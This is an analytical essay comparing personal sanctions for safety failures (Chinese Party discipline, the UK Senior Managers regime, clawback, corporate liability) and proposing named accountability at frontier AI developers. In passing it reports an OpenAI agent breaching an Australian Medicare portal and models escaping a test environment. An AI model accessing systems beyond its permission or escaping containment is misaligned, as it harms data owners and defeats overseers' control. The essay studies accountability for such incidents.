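The case for these sanctions looks particularly strong for supervising officials, because they have so little to gain from neglecting safety. An inspector who ignores a blocked ventilation shaft might get an easier week or a small bribe, and losing a promotion could easily outweigh either. The mine's owner might gain millions. Losing a year's income or being reprimanded may not outweigh that, so for owners the case rests mainly on the industry ban.

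Party discipline can be more likely than prosecution, partly because it requires less proof. The Party requires clear facts and solid evidence, but it doesn't have to convince an outside court, and it can act on weak supervision that no criminal code would cover. It can also match the sanction to the failure. If a deputy mayor read a worrying inspection report and merely filed it, a prosecutor would almost certainly drop the case, but the Party could issue an admonition. Many disasters come from a series of such small failures, and a graded system can respond to each of them.

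Sanctioning officials also makes it harder for a company to keep operating unsafely by paying fines. A mine owner may be willing to pay them, but an inspector who could lose their career over an accident at the mine has a reason to close it.

Another argument for these sanctions, that they are quick, is only partly true. The Goutou findings appeared about 17 months after the accident. An inquiry into 16 deaths at a mine in Pingdingshan took about 11 months (Zou, 2024). The State Council of China (2024) published its approved report on a restaurant explosion in Yinchuan, which killed 31 people, after about seven months. The inquiries were faster when more people had died, but three cases can't establish a pattern. Personal fines take longer still, because the penalty case opens only after the authorities approve the accident report. The department then normally has 90 days to decide, and up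 to 180 in the most complex cases. The chief executive of a mine like Goutou could therefore wait almost two years for a fine, which is slow but still much faster than the American courts were with Blankenship.

Removal for political reasons can be much faster. Ryan's *Heads roll over China's mine safety* describes how, in 2008, the governor of Shanxi province, Meng Xuenong, resigned and his vice-governor lost his post within two weeks of a deadly slide at a mine. The authorities can also detain people quickly. In May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine, also in Shanxi, killed at least 82 people, according to Xinhua's *State Council vows to thoroughly, uncompromisingly probe coal mine explosion* (2026). DW reported that the authorities had already placed one "responsible person" under control while the government was still correcting the death toll, which was too early for anyone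 to know much about who was at fault.

### What a self-criticism adds

A demotion doesn't require a written self-criticism, which raises the question of what the self-criticism is for. It could serve as a penalty, a source of information or a ritual.

Self-criticism can hurt as a penalty because colleagues hear it and later superiors will see the decision on file. How much it hurts depends on the official's prospects, so someone who hopes to become a provincial governor has far more to lose than someone who retires next spring. It costs the state almost nothing, and for a minor failing it may be a sensible alternative to ending a career.

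Self-criticism is much weaker as a source of information. An official who writes it after the Party's decision knows what the audience believes and has strong reason to agree. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgments to others. People thought more self-critically when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. When they knew the audience's views, they tended to adopt them, and when they had already committed themselves, they tended to defend what they had done. A self-criticism written after the decision, for an audience whose views are known, lacks the conditions that encouraged self-critical thinking in these experiments.

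The most useful information an official could disclose in a self-criticism is often risky to write down. For example, county officials might have ignored gas alarms because provincial leaders wanted more coal. An official who wrote that would be criticising the people who decide on promotions.

The regulation is better at encouraging officials to object before an accident. It can spare an official who was ignored after telling a superior that an order was wrong, unless the order was clearly illegal. This gives officials a reason to put their doubts in writing while there is still time to act on them. Investigators will usually learn more from such a memo than from a confession two years later.

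The better reason to keep self-criticism may be that colleagues hear it. They run similar counties or inspect similar mines, and they learn which shortcuts the Party will no longer overlook. The Party also claims to be reforming the official, and its regulation repeats an old slogan about punishing past mistakes to prevent future ones and curing the sickness to save the patient.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite developed a theory of when shaming might work in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). In what he called reintegrative shaming, people condemn the act, continue to treat the offender as someone worth having in the group, and eventually make it clear that the matter is over. Braithwaite expected this to reduce offending. In stigmatising shaming, people condemn the offender as a person and never stop. He expected this to increase offending, because outcasts have less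 reason to care what the group thinks and may find company among others who reject its rules.

The Chinese system includes both sanctions that reintegrate people and sanctions that cast them out. A lifelong industry ban is plainly meant to cast a person out, while sanctioned officials have a route back to normal appointments. Self-criticism before a small group of colleagues could also be reintegrative, but its history is discouraging. During the Cultural Revolution, crowds forced people to denounce themselves at mass meetings that often ended in violence.

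Some evidence, mostly from Australia, supports Braithwaite's theory. In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, Toni Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) found that Australian nursing homes complied better after visits by inspectors who disapproved of violations but stayed on good terms with the managers, and worse after visits by inspectors who stigmatised them. This is encouraging because the study involved regulated managers, although the inspectors weren't assigned at random. In *Recidivism Patterns in the Canberra Reintegrative Shaming Experiments*, Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and Daniel Woods (2000) reported on randomised trials that sent offenders either to court or to a meeting with the people affected by the offence. Young violent offenders committed fewer offences after the meetings than after court, but drink-drivers committed slightly more. Reintegration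 seems to work for some offenders and not others, and we don't know which group a mine manager resembles.

None of these studies tested a written self-criticism, and its effect is hard to measure in the Chinese system. Every sanctioned official has to write one, so there is no comparable group who lost their posts without doing so, and any change in their later conduct could equally come from the demotion. China's coal-safety record cannot isolate the effect either, because it reflects many other changes.

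Readmitting officials after their removal will also sometimes put an unfit person back in charge. The Party made Meng governor of Shanxi after he had lost his post as mayor of Beijing in 2003 over the handling of the SARS epidemic, though one career is weak evidence.

### OpenAI's apology in Sydney

Democratic governments also ask executives to account for themselves in public, usually without any formal penalty. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian government portal and copied unpublished statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found out on 11 August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a generic address for reporting software flaws, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

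OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he began with an apology and said the company's response was "not good enough". Sam Altman had declined to attend.

The hearing produced useful information. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon explains that OpenAI had wanted to learn more before it spoke to the organisations affected. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which meant that Australia could not rely on its own agencies to detect such incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that the company had begun to monitor models in real time during tests, and so had told New South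 Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

Kwon was much less specific about who had been at fault. He put the choice of a technical contact down to what "people were thinking", without saying who those people were or whether they included Altman. He apologised on behalf of the company, which isn't a personal sanction. The Chinese regulation would have started with the head of the organisation and required that person to explain their own decisions. Even someone who resented writing a self-criticism would have had to say who decided to wait a month.

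Accounts given after an incident also need to be checked against records from the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that government emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra as well. No OpenAI executive could have been expected to volunteer that information.

The hearing was a slight penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported in November that police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The government has since promised mandatory reporting of such incidents, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it plans a dedicated regulator with significant penalties. The apology does not deserve credit for these measures, because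 the government ordered the review behind them in September, before Kwon spoke.

Resignations and removals outside China can also mean less than they seem to. South Korea's prime minister, Chung Hong-won, offered to resign after the Sewol ferry sank in April 2014, killing more than 300 people, but the president failed to find a successor and kept him on. Boeing's board removed Dennis Muilenburg as chief executive in December 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. He left with about $62m in pay and pension benefits.

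Demotion frightens a Chinese official because the Party controls nearly every job the official could want next. An AI executive who loses a post usually keeps their shares and can raise money for a new company within weeks, so removal alone would not hurt them much or keep them away from dangerous systems. A government that copied the Chinese sanctions would also have to ban executives from the industry, and probably take some of their pay, to get a similar effect.

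### Scapegoats, forced confessions and appeals

The inquiry into the 2015 explosions at Tianjin port suggests that personal sanctions can reach senior officials. According to an account from the Beijing Institute of Technology, the inquiry proposed action against 123 people and recommended Party or government discipline for 74 of them, including five at provincial or ministerial level. Critics say that this approach finds scapegoats, because the public wants somebody punished after a disaster and a government that controls the inquiry can choose people it is willing to lose. The usual suspicion is that these people will be junior, and the Tianjin recommendations are evidence against it.

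Senior people can be scapegoats too. When the governor of Shanxi resigned, his temporary replacement was the director of the national work safety agency, which shared responsibility for the country's mines. Publicity also seems to affect who suffers. An analysis of coal-mine accidents and the careers of municipal Party secretaries found that negative media coverage made a secretary more likely to retire and less likely to be promoted. The effect depended heavily on whether the secretary had previously been a strong candidate for promotion, and it varied with time in office and the local political cycle. Two secretaries who are equally at fault may therefore face quite different futures if only one of them makes the news. That is hard to defend as justice, though it could still deter, because no official can be sure of avoiding coverage.

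The objection about forced confessions is stronger. The Party's regulation rewards officials who accept responsibility and requires heavier sanctions for lying and for shifting blame. Punishing lies is reasonable, but an innocent official who says that somebody else was responsible may look exactly like a guilty one who is shifting blame, and the people who made the accusation also judge which it is. Confessing is therefore the safest course. The Ministry of Emergency Management's measures show that this pressure isn't necessary, since they forbid a department to increase a penalty because somebody has defended themselves. A government could adopt the same rule for self-criticism and ask for a factual account before it decides on a sanction, which would probably make the accounts more truthful, though officials would express less contrition.

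The most serious objection to the Party's procedure is that it lacks independent review. An official has one month to appeal, must appeal to the organisation that imposed the sanction, and remains under sanction in the meantime. A higher Party body can correct a mistake, and officials who abuse their power to sanction others can be punished under the regulation, but no outsider has to look at the case. Inquiry teams have a similar weakness. Xinhua's *China's State Council sets up team to investigate Shanxi coal mine explosion* (2026) lists the national mine safety regulator and the Shanxi government among the members of the Liushenyu team, which had promised to establish whether regulators and local authorities were at fault. In the Anhui case, city leaders had called for strict accountability before the investigators reported.

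Investigators should question regulators and local officials as witnesses but not let them help write the findings, even if defenders of the system are right that these officials know the mines best and that a team without them would work more slowly.

But demotion and disqualification do not require a closed procedure. A company manager who faces an industry ban in China can demand a hearing, which is normally public and chaired by someone who did not investigate the case. The manager can then seek an administrative review or sue in court, although the ban usually stays in force until the case ends. Chinese courts may not often rule against a ministry, but in a country with independent courts, the same arrangement would meet most of the objection while causing some delay. A few weeks for a hearing is a small addition to an inquiry that has already lasted 17 months.

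## The case for naming responsible managers in advance

Chinese investigators work out who was responsible after an accident, whereas British banks must name the responsible managers in advance. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each of a bank's top managers has a written list of their responsibilities, and the regulators hold a copy. If the bank later breaks a rule, the regulators can look up whose job it was to prevent the breach, and can fine or ban that person if they did too little.

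Supporters think naming responsible managers in advance is fairer than Party discipline, because a manager can contest the case before an independent tribunal, and easier to use than prosecution, because regulators don't have to prove a crime. Managers who have signed for a risk also know they are responsible for it while there is still time to act.

The idea came out of the 2008 financial crisis. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that a parliamentary commission found senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. In the commission's words, "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime began with banks in 2016, and the government later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

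### Approval, statements and reasonable steps

A bank that wants to appoint a chief executive, a head of finance or a chair of its risk committee must first check that the candidate is honest and competent. It asks the candidate's employers over the past six years for references. The PRA, the FCA or both must then approve the candidate before they start work. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and interviewed about 5% of candidates. It had never formally rejected anyone, but firms withdrew 98 applications that year, some probably because they expected a refusal.

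Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. Some duties come with the post, so the head of operations is responsible for the bank's internal operations and technology. Others come from a list of "prescribed responsibilities", such as outsourcing and protecting whistleblowers, which the bank must divide among its senior managers. The bank also maps how the statements fit together, which should reveal any duty that nobody holds.

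A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulators' rules. To sanction a manager under the main statutory duty, a regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time, and that the manager didn't do what someone in that position could reasonably be expected to do to prevent the breach. A manager who checked carefully but was deceived by a supplier therefore has a good defence. A sanction requires a breach, not harm, although in practice harm often starts an investigation.

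In 2013, Parliament passed a law that put the burden of proof on senior managers. After a breach in their area, they would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The argument was that managers know best what they did, but the rule would also have punished careful managers who kept poor records. Parliament moved the burden to the regulators in 2016, before anyone had used the original rule.

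The same 2013 law created a separate crime for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the bank to fail, that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected, and that the decision did cause the failure. The offence is much harder to prove than the American offences that require no knowledge. Nobody appears to have been prosecuted for it, and it could not have applied to TSB because the bank did not fail.

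### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform from SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent company, Sabadell. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed and all 550 branches had problems. TSB did not fully resolve these problems until December. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca.

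According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable. He knew SABIS well because he had been chief executive of its Spanish company before joining TSB. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contracts with them.

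The few services TSB had already moved to the new platform had run into trouble. In October 2017 a report by Abarca and other executives found that SABIS had missed faults in testing and had recovered too slowly from incidents. Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about the tests it still had to finish, and that three of its four critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready. Most of the suppliers' confirmations came with caveats about unfinished work. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined these confirmations critically, and he did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he told the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was prepared and that the board could rely on its confirmation. The letter was not in the board's papers, and TSB decided to go ahead the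 next day.

Abarca did not verify what SABIS told him. Verifying it in April might not have saved the migration, because SABIS finished its outstanding tests on 17 April and a new letter might have been just as reassuring as the old one. A formal reassessment in late 2017 would have had a better chance of revealing the problems, which were mostly in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but the rule he broke concerns the steps a manager takes and doesn't require proof that the missing step would have worked.

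The PRA calculated the fine in five steps.

| Step | What the PRA decided | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Recover any profit from the breach | Abarca had made none | £0 |
| Set a percentage of annual income for seriousness | 15% of £777,357 | £116,600 |
| Adjust for aggravating or mitigating factors | He cooperated and had a clean record, but this did not justify a reduction | £116,600 |
| Increase the fine if it is too small to deter | No increase needed | £116,600 |
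| Apply any discount for early settlement | 30% off | £81,620 |

The final sum was less than six weeks of his income. The PRA did not find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly, and it did not ban him. A criminal prosecutor would not have taken up such a case. The regime can therefore penalise a kind of failure that comes before many accidents, in which a senior person accepts an assurance because checking it would be awkward or slow.

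It is harder to say whether a fine of £81,620 deters anyone. Abarca gained nothing from the breach, so even a modest fine could outweigh the convenience of not checking, if managers thought they were likely to be fined. But they would have to believe that a regulator would still pursue them after five years. The published notice may well have hurt Abarca more than the fine did, since any future employer can read it.

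### Deferred pay and clawback

A bank can act against a senior manager without waiting for its regulator. Banks pay part of senior managers' bonuses years late, and partly in shares, so that they can cancel what they have not yet handed over, which the industry calls malus. Clawback, or recovering a bonus already paid, is harder because the manager may have spent the money or may go to court. Suppose a manager earns a £1m bonus and the bank defers £600,000 of it. If a serious failure emerges the following year, the bank can withhold the £600,000 but has to pursue the manager for the other £400,000.

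The deferral has to last long enough for failures to be discovered. In October 2025 the UK regulators shortened the longest deferral periods for senior bankers to four years. A four-year period that began when TSB's migration failed would have ended a year before the PRA fined Abarca. A bank can act sooner on its own findings, but only if it is willing to judge its own executives.

In mid-2025 criminals stole the personal data of about 5.7 million Qantas customers from a platform used by one of the Australian airline's call centres. Only about two months later, the board announced that it had cut the annual bonuses of the chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, and other top executives by 15 percentage points. This cost Hudson A$250,000, roughly 4% of her total pay of A$6.3m for the year. The board treated the breach as a shared responsibility. That made the decision easy, but it also meant that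 an executive who had warned about the call centre would have lost as much as one who had ignored the warning.

Boards can go much further. In 2024 Qantas withheld about A$9.3m from its former chief executive, Alan Joyce, after several scandals, including the sale of tickets for flights it had already cancelled. It could do this mainly because it had not yet released his long-term share awards.

The best evidence on whether clawback changes conduct comes from accounting. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (2015), Lilian Chan and colleagues studied American companies that had adopted clawback voluntarily. After adopting it, the companies inflated their profits less through accounting judgments, which can lead to a correction and so to a clawback, and more through business decisions that cannot,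 such as cutting research spending. In total, they manipulated their profits about as much as before. Because these companies chose to adopt clawback, other differences between them and companies that did not may explain part of the result.

Executives evidently respond to clawback, but only to exactly what it penalises. If a safety clawback applied only to reported incidents, executives might keep their pay by reporting fewer of them. It would be safer to tie the clawback to missed tests or ignored warnings, which an auditor can find in the company's records.

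### What the evaluations found

In the PRA's survey of banks and insurers, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered fewer than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 institutions that the PRA regulates. But a well-chosen sample of about 120 firms can be informative. The bigger problem is that firms were giving their regulator an opinion of its own policy, and the PRA itself advised some caution for this reason. Reid's interviewees would speak only anonymously, which suggests that firms are careful about what they say about the regime.

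A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. These employees had less reason to flatter the regulator. But the mix of people surveyed changed over the period, and the survey had no comparison group outside the regime, so the rise is only weak evidence that the regime caused an improvement.

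The measured results are less impressive. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, or about one a year for every 2,200 of the around 7,850 senior manager posts. The PRA called the total modest. Firms also reported nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018 for which they had cut somebody's bonus, but the pay rules were older than the regime, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything to their effect.

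The PRA did not measure whether the regime reduced failures at banks. That would be very hard to do, because serious failures are rare and every large British bank came under the regime on the same day. The regime has clearly changed how banks allocate responsibility, but there is no comparable evidence that it has made them safer.

### Paperwork and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Banks complain mainly about paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports the responses to a consultation on reform that the government began in July 2025. Firms said they had to update statements of responsibilities when a manager delegated a task temporarily or when a reporting line changed. They complained more about certification, which covers staff below the senior managers. Firms must confirm every year that each of these people is fit for the job, and large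 firms reported making thousands of assessments that added little. Some firms also said the regime deters candidates from abroad, particularly Americans.

The government and the regulators want to halve the burden. Most of the first changes, listed in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), took effect on 24 April 2026. On 22 October the regulators proposed to abolish certification. They hope to change their rules in the second half of 2027, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), but Parliament must first pass a bill allowing them to.

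Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that compliance costs firms £434.5m a year and that the proposals would cut this by about 53%. Abolishing certification would save £133m a year, more than half the total saving. Complaints about paperwork are therefore largely about checking tens of thousands of less senior staff. Recording the responsibilities of a few dozen people at the top costs much less, so a government that copied only that part of the regime would avoid most of the expense.

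Some of the proposals do affect senior managers. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains that firms would only have to notify the FCA when they appoint people to certain senior posts, including the head of internal audit and the chair of the board's risk committee. Their duties would not change. In Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*, lawyers warn that firms could appoint unsuitable people under this change. How much protection would be lost depends on those withdrawn applications, because approval by a regulator that never formally refuses anyone is valuable only if it makes firms reconsider. The FCA accepts that its plans could introduce risk, and Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026) notes that the regulator is still considering alternatives, such as keeping certification for some roles.

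Under another proposal, which has received too little attention, firms would still have to keep their statements of responsibilities up to date but would no longer send revised versions to the regulators. The statement is useful because nobody can rewrite it after an incident. If the only current copy is inside the firm, the regulators should at least require the firm to keep every dated version.

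Managers can also produce paperwork out of fear, to protect themselves rather than to find problems, as critics of South Korea's law allege. The Abarca case is somewhat reassuring. He had a letter from the supplier and had signed an attestation, but the PRA fined him because he had not checked what was behind them. If regulators keep penalizing managers who rely on unchecked documents, managers will have less reason to collect them just to protect themselves.

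### Few managers pay a fine

The other common objection is that hardly anyone is punished. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and most of the cases it had concluded by then were about standards that predated the regime. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. The article predicted more fines within two years, but few of those investigations appear to have led to a fine.

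In 2018 the regulators fined a chief executive, Jes Staley of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and Barclays took another £500,000 from his bonus. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on his holding senior posts in finance, because he had approved a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. But both cases were about his personal conduct. Regulators much more rarely fine a manager for supervising something badly, as one did with Abarca.

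Supporters answer that fines are only a small part of how the regime works. The PRA describes it as mainly a tool for supervisors. When they find a weakness at a bank, they increasingly ask the bank which senior manager will fix it. That manager then knows that the regulator has their name. This could plausibly change behaviour without any fine, since criminological evidence shows that people fear exposure more than the formal penalty. But a supervisor's question will worry managers only if they think something unpleasant might follow, and with one notification a year for every 2,200 posts, they could reasonably expect no consequences.

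The objection is therefore partly right, because regulators can't credit the threat of sanctions for good behaviour while they impose so few. But the low numbers don't show that the regime has failed, since a regime that made everyone careful would also produce few cases. Regulators could strengthen the threat cheaply by taking more small cases, with small fines, soon after the breach.

### A statement of responsibilities for a frontier developer

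Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already assign some of these duties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job includes overseeing how the company applies the policy. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers to define who oversees severe risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the controls work. Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* proposes a similar division, in which research and product teams manage the risks, a separate risk function challenges those teams, and internal auditors check both.

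These arrangements are sensible, but TSB used the three lines of defence too, and its migration still failed. The British regime also names a person responsible for each duty, who can be penalised, and gives the regulator a copy of the list.

British regulators have considered AI under the regime, but only in financial firms. Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI governance is becoming named accountability* reports that the feedback they received was against creating a prescribed responsibility for AI. That makes sense in a bank, where AI is one tool among many and the head of lending can answer for the AI that helps to approve loans. At a frontier developer, AI is the whole business, so a single "head of AI risk" would be responsible for everything the company does while controlling very little of it. The statements would have to divide the work by decision, perhaps as follows.

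| What the manager would sign for | A reasonable step that an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Containing models during tests of their hacking ability | Before each test, someone outside the team tries to find a way out of the test environment |
| Deciding whether to release a model | The manager reads the full test results and records the reasons for the decision and any dissent |
| Protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | Outside specialists attack the company's defences, and the manager fixes what they find by a set date |
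| Reporting incidents | The company keeps a list of official contacts and a deadline for telling those affected |
| Funding and staffing safety work | The manager answers each written request for more people or time, and gives reasons for any refusal |

Statements like these would have helped after the incidents of 2026. After OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July, an investigator could have gone to one named person and asked who had approved the outside link and what they had done to check that it was safe. The Australian inquiry could have looked up whose job it was to report the Medicare breach.

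The statements would also have to match who holds the power. If a founder decides when to release models, the founder should sign for that decision. A company might prefer to name its head of safety, who would then take the blame for releases they had argued against. This is a good reason for a regulator to read the statements in advance, as the PRA and the FCA do, and to refuse any statement that gives a manager a responsibility without the authority to carry it out.

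Governments can't simply extend the British regime to AI, because it depends on licensing. A bank needs permission to operate, so its regulators can insist on approving its managers. AI developers generally don't need a licence, so a legislature would first have to create a regulator with the power to block senior appointments and staff who could judge whether precautions were reasonable.

The fines would also need to change. The PRA took 15% of a year's income from the job, including benefits, which is noticeable for a salaried banker but would barely affect a founder with a small salary and billions in shares. The company could do more by releasing an executive's share awards over several years and cancelling part of them if the executive skips a safety step they signed for. Boards can write that into new share awards without waiting for a law, though a founder who controls the board would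 have to agree.

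## The case against personal sanctions: company liability and blame-free reporting

One argument against personal sanctions is that the law should hold companies liable and leave them to discipline the individuals responsible. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a strong reason to do so, and it knows better than a prosecutor who those people are. Its board can also punish an executive without going to court, for example by cancelling share awards. A separate argument comes from aviation, where many safety specialists think that people who fear punishment stop reporting their mistakes, so dangers go unnoticed until they cause a crash.

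Opponents of personal sanctions can use both arguments, but the two are in tension. Punishment by an employer can deter staff from reporting mistakes, just as punishment by a court can, so a company that disciplined people as strictly as the economists hope might learn of fewer of them.

### Making the company pay

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, work through the economics. They start with a company that is strictly liable for the full harm of any accident. Each accident it prevents saves it exactly what the accident would have cost other people, so it will pay for any precaution that is worth its price. It will also charge more for a dangerous product, and customers will buy less of it. The company can pass its incentive on to an employee through pay. If

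pay without an accident − pay after an accident = harm

the employee also bears the whole cost of an accident and takes the right amount of care. No court has to work out what the employee knew or intended.

*Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?* (2009) concludes that governments can usually deter crime at the lowest cost to society by sanctioning the company alone. This spares employees the risk of a penalty and does not drive out productive companies that obey the law. Companies also bear part of the cost of personal fines, because employees who risk a fine want higher pay. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, show that a company can cancel the effect of a fine on a manager by giving that manager a larger stake in the profits from the start. A ban on indemnification would not prevent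 this, because the company never reimburses the manager for the fine.

Company liability can even help the authorities reach individuals. The law professor John Coffee (2022) thinks executives can be deterred but senior ones are hard to identify and prosecute. A company that faces prosecution has a stronger reason to watch its staff, report what it finds and hand over the people responsible.

Polinsky and Shavell nevertheless favour public penalties for employees in many cases, because a company can seldom cut an employee's pay by as much as the harm the employee causes. In one of their examples, an employee can cause a $500,000 accident. Taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 and cuts the chance of the accident from 4% to 1%, which prevents $15,000 of expected harm. The most the company can do after an accident is withhold the year's pay. To attract a careful employee who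 wants $30,000 after the cost of care, it must offer about $32,323. But a careless employee keeps that pay 96% of the time and can expect about $31,030, which is more than the careful employee's $30,000, even though the company is liable for the full harm.

If the state can also take $100,000 from the employee after an accident, the company has to raise the pay to $33,333. A careful employee can then still expect $30,000, while a careless one can expect only $28,000. The company's total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it has fewer accidents to pay for.

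A company can also raise pay so that staff have more to lose. Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (1997) gives the example of a control room operator at a nuclear power plant who could earn $50,000 elsewhere. The company might pay $70,000, since an operator who fears losing such a good job will be more careful. A salary of $120,000 might be better for the public, but the company counts the extra pay as a cost and will stop earlier. Any salary would be far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars of injury that the operator could cause.

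### A $10bn company and a $100bn disaster

Companies can also be unable to pay for the damage they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. An electricity company worth $100m may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

Suppose an AI developer has $10bn of assets and wants to release a system that could cause a $100bn disaster. It can spend $300m on safeguards first. The law makes it liable for all the harm, but it can pay at most $10bn.

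| | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 2% | 0.5% |
| Profit before safeguards and liability | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |
| Cost of safeguards | $0 | $0.3bn |
| Expected liability, limited to $10bn | $0.2bn | $0.05bn |
| Expected gain to the company | $1bn | $0.85bn |
| Expected harm to other people | $2bn | $0.5bn |
| Net value to society | −$0.8bn | $0.4bn |

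The safeguards would cost $300m and prevent $1.5bn of expected harm, but they would reduce the company's expected liability by only $150m, so the company leaves them out. With $20bn of assets it would break even on the safeguards, and with more it would buy them. A company can therefore have enough financial reason to buy safeguards even if it couldn't pay for the whole disaster. Alphabet, which owns Google, could pay $100bn, but many smaller developers could not.

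Shavell also finds that a negligence rule works better than strict liability when a company's assets would not cover the harm. If the company were liable only when it had left out the safeguards, buying them would save it the whole $200m of expected liability. That is still less than the $300m they cost, but the company would break even on them with $15bn of assets rather than $20bn.

The shareholders may lose even less than the company does. If lenders supplied $6bn of the $10bn, the shareholders have only $4bn at stake, and the safeguards are worth $60m to them. Atkinson's *Corporate Sanctions and Capital Structure* shows that shareholders can profit from wrongdoing even when the penalty equals the harm and detection is certain, because creditors and employees bear some of the cost. Detection is usually far from certain, and Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds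 at large listed companies come to light. The standard remedy is to divide the harm by the probability of being held liable. That would triple the payment here, but a smaller harm would then be enough for the payment to exceed the company's assets.

Insurance is the obvious remedy, but the developer has little reason to buy it, because nine-tenths of the premium for $100bn of cover would pay for losses it would never have to bear. A government could make insurance compulsory, and an insurer that could check the safeguards would charge less to companies that had them. But it is hard to see who would sell $100bn of cover for a risk that nobody can estimate well. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States handled the same difficulty in nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a radiological accident at the most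 insurance the industry can get. Victims should receive that money quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage. Shavell (2005) discusses another remedy, which is to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. A minimum a little above $20bn would work in the example, although it would also keep out careful small companies.

Liability also comes too late for some kinds of harm. A court can compensate a business whose records an AI agent deleted, but after a disaster that killed thousands of people, it could only divide up $10bn, or ten cents for every dollar of harm. Liability can therefore protect people from such a disaster only if the threat of it helps prevent one.

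A personal sanction imposed only after the disaster has much the same weakness. Suppose the chief executive owns 5% of the company, so that leaving out the safeguards is worth $7.5m to them. The chance of the sanction would be 2% at most, so it would have to cost them more than $375m to deter them. If inspectors found half of all missing safeguards before release, a sanction worth a little over $15m would be enough. A fine on the company of a little over $300m would also be enough, and a $10bn company could pay it. The shortage of assets is therefore mainly a reason to inspect before release, and only sometimes a reason to punish individuals.

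There is a reason to punish individuals when the people who decide don't bear the company's losses. A manager with few shares and a bonus for releasing on time may leave out the safeguards, even though the fine would cost the company more than it saved by omitting them. A board that wanted to avoid the fine could change the bonus. But if breaking the rule remains profitable after the fine, Admati and colleagues show that the board can strengthen the manager's incentive to break it, offsetting much or all of the effect of a higher fine.

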